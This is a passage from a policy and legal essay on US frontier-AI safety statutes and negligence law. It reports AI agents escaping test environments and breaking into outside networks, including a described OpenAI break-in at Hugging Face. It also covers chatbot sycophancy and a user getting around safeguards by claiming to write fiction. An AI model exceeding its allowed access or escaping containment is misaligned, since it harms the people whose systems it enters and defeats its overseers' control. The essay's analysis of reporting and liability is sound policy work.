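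Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its entire text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the compromise that followed, which took much of its wording from California and kept several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the act's effective date as January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's law.

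Illinois became the third state to adopt the definition when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on July 7, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). On July 8, OpenAI's agents reached the internet, which showed what was wrong with the definition.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
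|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the safety plan and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
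| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Would cover a break-in like Hugging Face's | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The shorter deadlines make no difference to an event that nobody has to report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also adds an audit requirement. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The audit report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, including the requirement that a developer follow its own safety plan. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

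This is an improvement on the voluntary investigation that followed the break-in. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. An Illinois auditor could examine both, as far as they relate to the safety plan, even if no one had been hurt.

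But the audit covers only the section of the act on safety plans and public disclosures. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so the auditor need not check whether a company reported everything it should have. An annual audit is also too slow to warn anyone about an incident as it happens, though a review in early 2029 of what happened in July 2028 might help prevent the next one.

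### The first year of SB 53

There has been little visible enforcement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. She added that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. SB 53 has one provision suited to such a case, since a large developer that fails to comply with its own safety plan can face a penalty even if nobody was injured, but whether it works here depends on how much OpenAI promised in its plan.

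In November 2026, a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, published the most thorough study of SB 53's implementation, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, the state checks it, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. The group calls the law a critical first step and says more should follow, including making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Since contributing to the study, one member has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI, so the group knows the subject well but is not entirely detached from it.

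The criticism about incidents deserves more weight than its place in a list suggests. If SB 53 is meant to produce evidence, incident reports should be its most valuable product, yet the law did not require one for the most informative incident of its first year. The state may have learned something from OpenAI's quarterly summaries of internal risk, but these cover the company's assessments, not its accidents. They are also confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the state learned, if anything.

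The public learned about the break-in because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI chose to disclose it. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. If Hugging Face's customer data had been taken, Hugging Face might therefore have had to disclose the breach publicly, while OpenAI, whose models broke in, had no such duty.

### Wording that would have caught the break-in

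Several small changes to SB 53 would cover Scenario B without an entirely new kind of law. OpenAI's own timeline makes it possible to see what each change would have achieved.

The simplest change is to restore the July 2025 draft, so that a loss of control counts if it causes financial loss or property damage. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident, but the earlier escapes would still have gone unreported because no outsider seems to have lost anything in them. The draft replaces bodily injury with financial injury but still requires a victim.

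New York's original wording goes further because it covers near misses. US airlines must already notify federal investigators of an in-flight fire even if no one is hurt, and some bills in Congress would apply the same idea to AI. The agents that took control of an OpenAI server on June 26 had plainly caused a failure of technical controls. The wording's weak point is that it also requires "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a company can argue that taking over one server is far from causing mass casualties. Without some such limit, however, a duty to report every model that does something its user did not request could overwhelm the state with reports, since AI agents often misread instructions.

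A better trigger would be an observable fact about the model. A statute could require a developer to report whenever a frontier model gains access to a computer or network the developer meant to keep it out of, whether or not this harms anyone. The developer can check this in its own logs, and nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents on the internet without permission around May 26. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, OpenAI would have had to report it by about June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The alarm on June 27 would have required a second report, due by June 30 under a 72-hour rule like those of New York and Illinois, or by July 12 under the 15-day deadline. By July 12, the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

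A duty that covered only access to outside networks would probably produce a manageable number of reports. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. Covering a developer's internal computers as well would produce more reports, but it would also include the June incident, which was the best warning OpenAI had. A possible compromise is to require a brief notice for internal breaches and a full report for external ones.

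The exemption for evaluations also needs a limit. Developers would test less if they had to report every time they provoked bad behaviour in a test, which justifies exempting what a model does inside the test environment. The exemption should end when the model leaves that environment, because the purpose of the test makes no difference to the people whose computers it enters.

Failed escape attempts are harder to write into a reporting rule than successful escapes. A failed attempt is useful evidence of a model's tendencies, and a legislature could require developers to report attempts as well as successes. But containment tests deliberately provoke attempts, and a company that looked hard for them would report far more than one that did not look. Reporting totals in a regular summary would be more sensible than filing a separate report for each attempt.

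All of these triggers depend on the developer noticing. Anthropic learned of its break-ins only when it reviewed old records, and a duty that begins on discovery would have required nothing of it until then. OpenAI's proposal for mandatory monitoring would fill that gap, so the two reforms should be enacted together.

The remaining option is to rely on the developer's own safety plan. Breaking that plan already violates California law and will violate New York law from January 2027. Illinois will require companies to follow their plans from 2028. None of these duties depends on an injury. But companies write the plans themselves, and a company that can be penalized for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models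 crossed certain lines. Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise less by requiring plans to include certain rules. One such rule could bar a developer from running hacking tests with the safeguards off until it has closed every known route out of the test environment. Even that rule would not have contained OpenAI's agents, which escaped through a weakness the company had missed, so someone would also have to look for unknown routes.

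A prompt report alone would not have stopped the attack either. The Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it to other authorities, but SB 53 does not give the office the power to halt a test.

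## Whether chatbot death suits could create a general duty of care

Fear of a lawsuit might persuade a company not to run a dangerous test that officials have no power to stop. The sceptics' third premise is that lawsuits cannot substitute for that power, because they need an injured plaintiff. Dozens of injured plaintiffs have now sued AI companies, and many of them are relatives of people who killed themselves after talking to a chatbot. If these families win, lawyers will cite their victories to argue that AI developers owe everyone a duty of care, including people whom an escaped AI system might hurt. That could work only if a court rules on the duty in terms broad enough to cover strangers.

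### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff suing in negligence must prove all four of its elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a roofer throws old tiles off a house and one hits a passer-by. The roofer has a duty to take reasonable care not to hurt people walking below, and breaches it by throwing tiles without looking. To prove causation, the passer-by must show that the tile, not an earlier fall, broke their shoulder. The broken shoulder is the damage. If the tile lands on an empty pavement, nobody can sue, however careless the roofer was.

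Causation is especially hard to prove in the chatbot cases because the company can argue that the user would have died anyway, or that the user's own decision came between the chatbot's words and the death. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence claims are likely to depend on causation and on the facts of each case.

In product liability, the plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective. A kettle might have a cracked handle, a design that lets steam scald the user's hand, or no warning about a danger that buyers can't see. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the maker was careless. But this rule applies to products, and courts have typically treated software as a service.

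In 2023 a California state judge refused to treat social media platforms as products but let negligence claims go ahead, while a federal judge in the same state considered the apps feature by feature and allowed some product liability claims. The families suing over chatbots could therefore fail to show that chatbots are products and still win on negligence.

### Who has to follow a court's decision

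Most lawsuits never produce a rule that anyone else has to follow. Early on, the defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge decides whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would make a valid claim. A ruling that lets the case go on doesn't establish that the allegations are true, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

A settlement binds only the people who sign it, and the company usually pays without admitting fault. The judge never decides the legal question. A jury's verdict binds the parties to that case, but another jury can reach the opposite conclusion on similar facts. However, a company that has fully litigated an issue and lost sometimes can't contest it again against a new plaintiff.

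An appellate decision makes law for people outside the case. A published decision of the California Court of Appeal binds trial courts throughout the state, and the California Supreme Court has the last word on California negligence law, but neither court's decisions bind courts in Florida. Federal judges who hear negligence cases normally apply state law, so they have to predict how the state's highest court would rule, and state judges may ignore the prediction.

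Litigation can still change an industry without any binding decision. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026), by the defence lawyer Hayden Miller, compares the chatbot suits with those over opioid painkillers. Courts consolidated 64 opioid cases in 2017, and suits by states, cities and tribes have since helped bring the total above 3,000. Many of the suits alleged a public nuisance, which avoided some of the difficulties of proving a product claim. AI companies could face similar litigation, but the number of suits would put most pressure on them over harms that have already happened thousands of times.

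### The cases in December 2026

The most advanced case ended without a trial. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, denied most of the companies' requests to dismiss the case. A statement published by the Center for Humane Technology celebrated the decision. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* notes that the negligence and failure-to-warn claims went ahead, and that Conway was cautious about extending free speech protection to a chatbot's output so early in the case.

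A negligence claim fails without a duty, so Conway must have thought that the facts Garcia alleged could support one. But she did not find that the companies had been careless or had caused the death. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this suit and others over underage users, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, so it remains one trial judge's view of one state's law.

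The parents of Adam Raine, the teenager after whom California named its chatbot law, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On February 3, 2026, a judge signed the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which puts the Raines' suit and others before one judge without merging them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48.

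By December 1 there were 33 such suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some plaintiffs are the alleged victims themselves. Tech Justice Law filed three suits in October, two of them for people who say they are recovering from psychosis caused by ChatGPT (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

These cases are at an early stage. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August Judge Ethan Schulman was still choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on December 1, the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

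Google faces a similar suit over its Gemini chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that the family of Jonathan Gavalas sued in federal court in San Jose on March 4. They allege that he considered a "mass casualty attack" and then killed himself under the chatbot's influence. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists a first case conference for June 2, and the court does not seem to have ruled on duty since.

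| Case | Court | Stage in early December 2026 | What the court has decided about duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal, Florida | Settled | Let the negligence claim go ahead in May 2025 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and 32 coordinated suits | State, California | Before trial | Apparently nothing |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | Federal, California | Before trial | Apparently nothing |
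| Murder-suicide suit against OpenAI | Federal, California | Going ahead after the judge refused to halt it | Nothing |
| Florida State University shooting suit against OpenAI | Federal, Florida | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss it | Apparently nothing |

The plaintiffs' central claims are that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of the coordinated cases, in which the family of a 23-year-old blames the upgrade to GPT-4o for the 23-year-old's mental illness and suicide. No jury has decided whether any of these claims are true.

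### The user

The plaintiffs are most likely to establish a duty to the person who talked to the chatbot. In Florida, a defendant whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk generally owes a duty to the people inside it. California's default rule is even broader and requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others. Its courts make exceptions after weighing several factors, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how the duty would burden the defendant and affect the community.

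The best argument for a duty is that the company designed the chatbot. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and offered to help him write a suicide note. Their complaint is about what OpenAI's own product did, which distinguishes OpenAI from a passer-by, who usually has no legal duty to save a stranger.

American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to send a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, partly because such a duty could discourage people from offering counselling. OpenAI could similarly argue that a company afraid of lawsuits would make its chatbot refuse to talk to anyone in distress. But the counsellors were accused only of doing too little, so the analogy is weak if a jury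 believes the Raines.

OpenAI's better defences concern breach and causation. The policy analyst Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* that the Raines' complaint rarely mentions the chatbot encouraging their son to get help, though it probably did so many times. Ball also notes that the complaint itself makes clear that the son often got around the chatbot's safeguards by saying he was writing fiction.

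A harm-specific statute can help plaintiffs like these through a doctrine called negligence per se. Plaintiffs in four of the eight cases in the coordination motion rely on it. In California, someone injured by a violation of a statute can ask the court to presume that the violator was negligent, and the violator can try to rebut that presumption. The injury must be the kind the statute aims to prevent, and the victim must belong to the group it protects. A drugstore that illegally sells fireworks to a child could face the presumption if the child is burned, but not if the child trips over the box.

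If a chatbot company ignored its duty under SB 243 to keep a suicide-prevention protocol, a bereaved family would have a useful argument, but the violation would not help a company that had been hacked. Families of people killed in a catastrophe might try to use SB 53 in the same way, because it exists to protect the public from catastrophes. Judges would first have to decide whether a statute that only the attorney general can enforce may support a private claim.

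### People whom the user attacks

Courts are more hesitant to impose a duty of care when the user hurts somebody else. In general, nobody has a duty to control another person or to warn that person's victims. Special relationships are an exception, most famously in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient at a university hospital told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him, released him when he seemed rational, and never warned Tarasoff, whom he then killed.

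The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Lior (2026) explains in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, and another 17 permit it. California therapists can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

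Lior, a law professor, argues that courts could place a narrow version of this duty on AI companies. A therapist has to break a patient's confidence to warn someone, but chatbot users have much weaker rights to confidentiality. AI companies also already run software that flags dangerous conversations. Lior's example is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people and then died. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's account in June 2025, after staff reviewed conversations its software had flagged. They considered telling the police but decided the messages did not show an immediate risk of severe physical harm.

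Seven suits over the shooting followed in April. The plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson (2026), says the suits allege that OpenAI knew about the shooting eight months in advance. That goes much further than the facts OpenAI has disclosed. A user's messages alarmed its staff, but that doesn't mean the company knew this user would attack a particular place.

The objection to extending *Tarasoff* is that even trained psychiatrists predict violence badly, and the people who review flagged chats have less training and many more users to judge. A company that reported every violent remark to the police would report many people who pose no threat, such as novelists and angry teenagers. Lior also warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring, since a company may have no duty to act on threats it doesn't know about, though courts would probably reject deliberate ignorance as a defense.

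*Tarasoff* also depends on a victim who is reasonably identifiable. The California Supreme Court applied that limit in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), after a county released a teenager who had said he would kill some young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the public because he had not named a target. Courts in other states ask only whether the danger was foreseeable. Under California's approach, an AI company that knew a user was preparing a biological weapon to release in a city might have no *Tarasoff* duty to its residents.

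*Tarasoff* matters less if the plaintiff can show that the chatbot itself encouraged the attack. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges this. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI answered that it could not have known about the plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. This reply is strong against a claim that OpenAI should have called the police, but weaker against a claim that it built a product that encourages violence, because a manufacturer can foresee a type of accident without knowing who will have one.

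Two other rulings have come close to this question without deciding it. In one, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide while the state cases went ahead. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his reasoning that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that it might know about self-harm but not about harm to others, or the reverse. Winning a suicide case may therefore do little to help plaintiffs in a case about an attack.

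The same month, a San Francisco judge granted a woman's request that OpenAI keep blocking the account of a man who was allegedly stalking and threatening her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order came within days of her suit and did not settle whether OpenAI owed her a duty of care. She was also identifiable as the alleged target, so she fits *Tarasoff* better than most shooting victims would.

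### Strangers hurt by a system nobody directed

In one respect, the duty gets stronger when an AI system acts on its own and hurts people who have never used it, because no criminal stands between the company and the victim. Anyone who creates a risk of physical injury must ordinarily take reasonable care toward the people it foreseeably endangers, so a quarry owner whose runaway truck crushes a pedestrian can't escape liability on the ground that they had never met.

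Scenario C, in which an AI system outside its developer's control contributes to many deaths, looks a lot like the runaway truck. The families would not need *Tarasoff*, because they would be accusing the developer of losing control of its own system, not of failing to control a customer. In California, AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the system's autonomy, leaving foreseeability as its main defence.

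The best argument against a duty is the scale of the harm. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman alleged that she caught COVID-19 from her husband, who was infected at work because his employer ignored health rules. The California Supreme Court accepted that this was foreseeable but held that employers owed no duty to their workers' households, because the potential liability was enormous and could have disrupted essential services. A developer whose model contributed to an epidemic would cite this case.

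The comparison with *Kuciemba* is weak, though. A duty there would have exposed nearly every employer in California to suits over a virus that none of them had made. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they choose to create the danger. A court that wanted to limit the duty could confine it to physical injuries caused by a developer losing control of its model.

Scenario B involves no bodily injury, which causes a different problem. When an AI system breaks into another firm's computers, the firm mostly loses money, and negligence law usually does not compensate purely financial losses. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of residents out of their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that those businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged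 their property. A hacked company might persuade a court that altered files are damaged property, but that argument is harder to make for files that were only copied, because the originals are unchanged.

The hacking statutes offer little help here. According to a post in Techdirt's *negligence* archive, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, which leaves open which person. A negligence claim avoids that question because the hacked company only has to show that the developer was careless about containment, but the claim then faces the rule on financial loss.

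### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, makes the most developed argument for leaving this to the courts, at least for now. Ramakrishnan observes that tort law governs a new technology even before any legislature has acted. Since the United States only lightly regulates frontier models before harm occurs, negligence is already the main law on the physical injuries they cause. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should stay at the centre of the tort system's approach because it is general enough to cover all the uses of a model that can work as a chatbot, a programmer and a scientist.

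Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it takes more account of a model's benefits. A company rarely collects the full value of those benefits, so if it had to pay for every harm, including misuse that no reasonable precaution would have stopped, it might withhold a model that does far more good than harm. Product liability fits badly where a company uses a model internally or gives its weights away. The poor fit for internal use matters for loss of control, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

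But Ramakrishnan thinks existing negligence law is inadequate and proposes that judges change it in two ways. One is to widen the duty of care to cover financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This would fill the gap in Scenario B almost exactly. A break-in by an AI agent closely resembles a burglary by a person, so the hacked company could recover its losses, while the shops near the gas leak still could not.

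The other change would make breach easier to prove. If the brakes on a new car fail in its first week, a court may let the jury infer that the car was defective even if nobody can find the broken part. Ramakrishnan would apply a similar malfunction doctrine to AI. When a model does something like an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could take the case to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken proper care.

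The malfunction doctrine would help nearly all victims, since few can find out what happened inside an AI company. It might also be harsh on a careful developer, because a jury that has just heard how an AI system robbed a hospital may not listen closely to expert evidence about containment. It could also discourage developers from disclosing incidents. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them, and under this doctrine that disclosure would have given them most of their case.

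Ramakrishnan recognises that tort law in general gives a developer that expects to be sued a reason not to investigate the risks of its own models or publish what it finds, although society relies on developers to do that work. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and that the country urgently needs regulation that applies in advance. Ramakrishnan, who makes the leading case for applying negligence law to frontier AI, therefore accepts much of the sceptics' premise about lawsuits. The main disagreement is over whether judges should bother to improve negligence law in the meantime. Ramakrishnan is right that they should, because a legislature may take years to act and an accident could come first.

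### Ball's objections to policy by lawsuit

Ball is more worried about what judges and juries might do. The Raines want a court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, obtain parental consent, end conversations about suicide methods, tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and submit to quarterly audits. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that this "amounts to public policy". A legislature would hold hearings on such rules, and companies, doctors and civil liberties groups could object, whereas only the two sides take a full part in a lawsuit.

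One case could also establish broad new theories of liability for the whole industry, and might undo the clauses software companies use to disclaim responsibility for what their products do. Ball thinks an unchecked tort system could crush the American AI industry through frivolous claims and claims over harms a company could not reasonably have prevented. Ball wants legislation that guides judges in applying tort law to AI without shielding developers, and technical standards for how a chatbot should treat children and people in distress.

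Ball makes a good case for suits like the Raines', however, and does not regard theirs as an abuse. Legislators in Europe, Colorado and California wrote long AI laws that never mentioned sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, which is at the centre of the Raines' case. A family that had suffered the harm brought it to court. Ball infers that governments can't design good AI rules from the top down and have to discover them through concrete injuries.

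That inference is plausible for chatbots, because a company can learn from one death and prevent the next, but waiting for harm is a bad way to learn about an engineered epidemic. Ball's argument for lawsuits therefore supports the sceptics on catastrophic risk. The objection about democratic process is less pressing in California than when the Raines sued, because the legislature has since written its own rules on risk assessments, crisis protocols and audits for chatbots that children use.

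### Writing the duty into a statute

Congress could settle some of these disputes. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. This would end the argument about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which OpenAI relies on in the San Francisco cases. Congress has not enacted the bill.

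In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a senior Senate Democrat released a separate framework on catastrophic risks on the same day. This is the usual division, in which lawsuits deal with injuries that have already happened and regulation aims to prevent future ones.

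A statutory right to sue would help the families in Scenario C, who could skip years of argument over whether the law applies to AI. It would help less in Scenario B if it depended on product liability, because a company testing a research model has not sold anyone a product. Neither problem would have arisen in the same way under SB 1047, which was vetoed. The attorney general could sometimes have enforced that bill's duty of care before anyone was hurt.

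Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, thinks the suits could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated". In Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, he suggests they could lead to requirements to test models for specific harms before release, but admits that such rules would be narrower than the broad safety testing some people want.

### What a win would settle for Scenarios B and C

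If the Raines won a large verdict, a trial judge in Scenario C would not have to follow it. If OpenAI settled during the appeal, as companies often do, the case would set no precedent. OpenAI has strong reasons to settle the cases that look worst for it, so the appeals that produce a binding rule may well come from cases with weaker claims.

Suppose the California Supreme Court upholds the verdict and rules that AI developers owe their users a duty of care. The families in Scenario C could cite the decision to show that developers have no general immunity from negligence law, but the developer would reply that the dead had never used its model. If the court had relied on the trust that a lonely teenager places in a chatbot, the decision would do little for the families of people who had never heard of the system that killed them. It would help them a lot if it rested on the general rule that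 whoever creates a danger must take reasonable care, though they could invoke that rule without the decision.

The Raines' case would not settle what counts as reasonable care in Scenario C either. The jury in that case would hear about crisis hotlines, age checks and when a chatbot should end a conversation. The dispute in Scenario C would be over containment, monitoring and whether staff should have stopped a test after an alarm. The families would also have to prove causation differently, by tracing the deaths to the system's actions, perhaps through logs that only the developer holds.

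A win for the Raines would settle almost nothing for the hacked company in Scenario B. Their claim is over the death of their son, while the company has lost money and some secrets, so a court could uphold their entire claim without deciding whether negligence law covers financial loss caused by an AI system. The company would need a judge to accept something like Ramakrishnan's wider duty. A hacking case is the natural place to argue for that duty, though Hugging Face does not plan to bring one.

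A defeat for the families would also have limited effect. AI companies may argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, or that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, also covers chatbot output. If an appeals court agreed, the ruling could end most suits over harmful conversations. It would do little for a developer whose system had broken into a hospital's computers, because neither defence was meant to cover hacking.

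## What a lawsuit can do before anyone is hurt

Almost every lawsuit over a chatbot began after a death or an injury. In Scenario A, where an AI model is helping someone make a biological weapon, a lawsuit at that point would come too late. A lawsuit that could prevent the harm would have to come from people who are in danger but not yet hurt, and American courts dismiss most such suits. Defenders of liability therefore rely mainly on deterrence, which weakens once the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

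### Suing over a risk

Suppose a San Francisco resident reads about OpenAI's escaped agents and sues the company for endangering the public. A federal court will hear the case only if the resident has standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the company caused, and that the court could remedy.

The Supreme Court applied the requirement of imminent injury strictly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They feared it was listening to their conversations with clients and sources, and some had paid to travel so they could talk in person. The Court held, five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk". It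 added that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they fear. Under that rule, stockpiling masks for fear of an engineered epidemic would not by itself give someone standing to sue.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is closer to AI because the company had done something wrong. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent this false information to businesses about 1,853 of them, and the Court let those people claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had not sent their files to any business. The Court said that a risk of future harm might justify a court order to prevent it, but not damages for the risk alone. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, but has not yet done so, is somewhat like one of the unsent files, because it poses a risk but has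 not yet caused harm.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, but a negligence claim in a state court still requires damage, and exposure to a danger seldom counts. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railway worker had spent about an hour a day covered in asbestos dust under Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover for his fear of cancer under the federal law on railway injuries, because he had no symptoms. His risk was far easier to measure than the San Francisco resident's.

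### Orders to stop and bills for check-ups

A judge can issue an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, before any harm occurs. One example is the order that kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked. The plaintiff normally has to show that serious harm is likely, and an earlier injury may not be enough. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a driver unconscious during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court held that he could not get an order against chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. A hacked company that asked a federal court to stop a developer's tests would have to show that the developer's agents were likely to attack it again.

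Nuisance law goes a little further. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a toxic waste site and made its owner dig up the waste. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape. None of the villagers had to fall ill first, because the court found it highly probable that the site would injure them. One justice thought that a lower probability should be enough when the harm would be severe, which is also how the appeals court in Washington read the Clean Air Act in *Ethyl Corp.*

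That justice's rule would suit catastrophic AI risk, but a plaintiff would still need evidence of the probability. Engineers can gather such evidence by drilling into the ground above a mine, but experts on AI disagree about whether loss of control is plausible at all. A private plaintiff in a public nuisance case also usually has to show an injury different from everyone else's, which would be hard if an epidemic threatened everyone.

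Some states also let healthy people recover the cost of medical tests after exposure to a poison. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court allowed this for families whose wells contained toxic waste from a tyre factory, although none of them had cancer. The rule could help people who had breathed in a released pathogen, but in Scenario A there has been no release, so there is nothing to test for.

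### The Hand formula

Liability works in advance mainly through deterrence. The best-known statement of the idea is in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge whose attendant had been away for 21 hours broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If a $1,000 fence would prevent a one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 injury, the owner should build it, because the expected loss is $5,000.

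A company that expects courts to apply this formula has a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, without an official telling it which ones. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes the case for relying on this effect in AI. Courts judge each accident on its facts, so nobody has to keep a rulebook up to date, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. In one of the article's hypothetical cases, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from their test environment and damages millions of machines. The article concludes that the developer would plausibly be liable under existing law.

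But van der Merwe and colleagues also think the country should prefer regulation if it has to choose. One of their reasons, which comes from Shavell, is that a company cannot lose more in a lawsuit than it has. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how that limit affects the company's decisions.

An AI developer worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. It could halve the risk by spending $200 million a year on better containment.

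| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $500 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss with better containment | $250 million | $25 million |
| Saving from better containment | $250 million | $25 million |
| Cost of better containment | $200 million | $200 million |
| Worth buying? | Yes | No |

Under the Hand formula, the developer is negligent, since it refuses to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $250 million. But it has no financial reason to spend the money, because a court could collect only a tenth of the damages.

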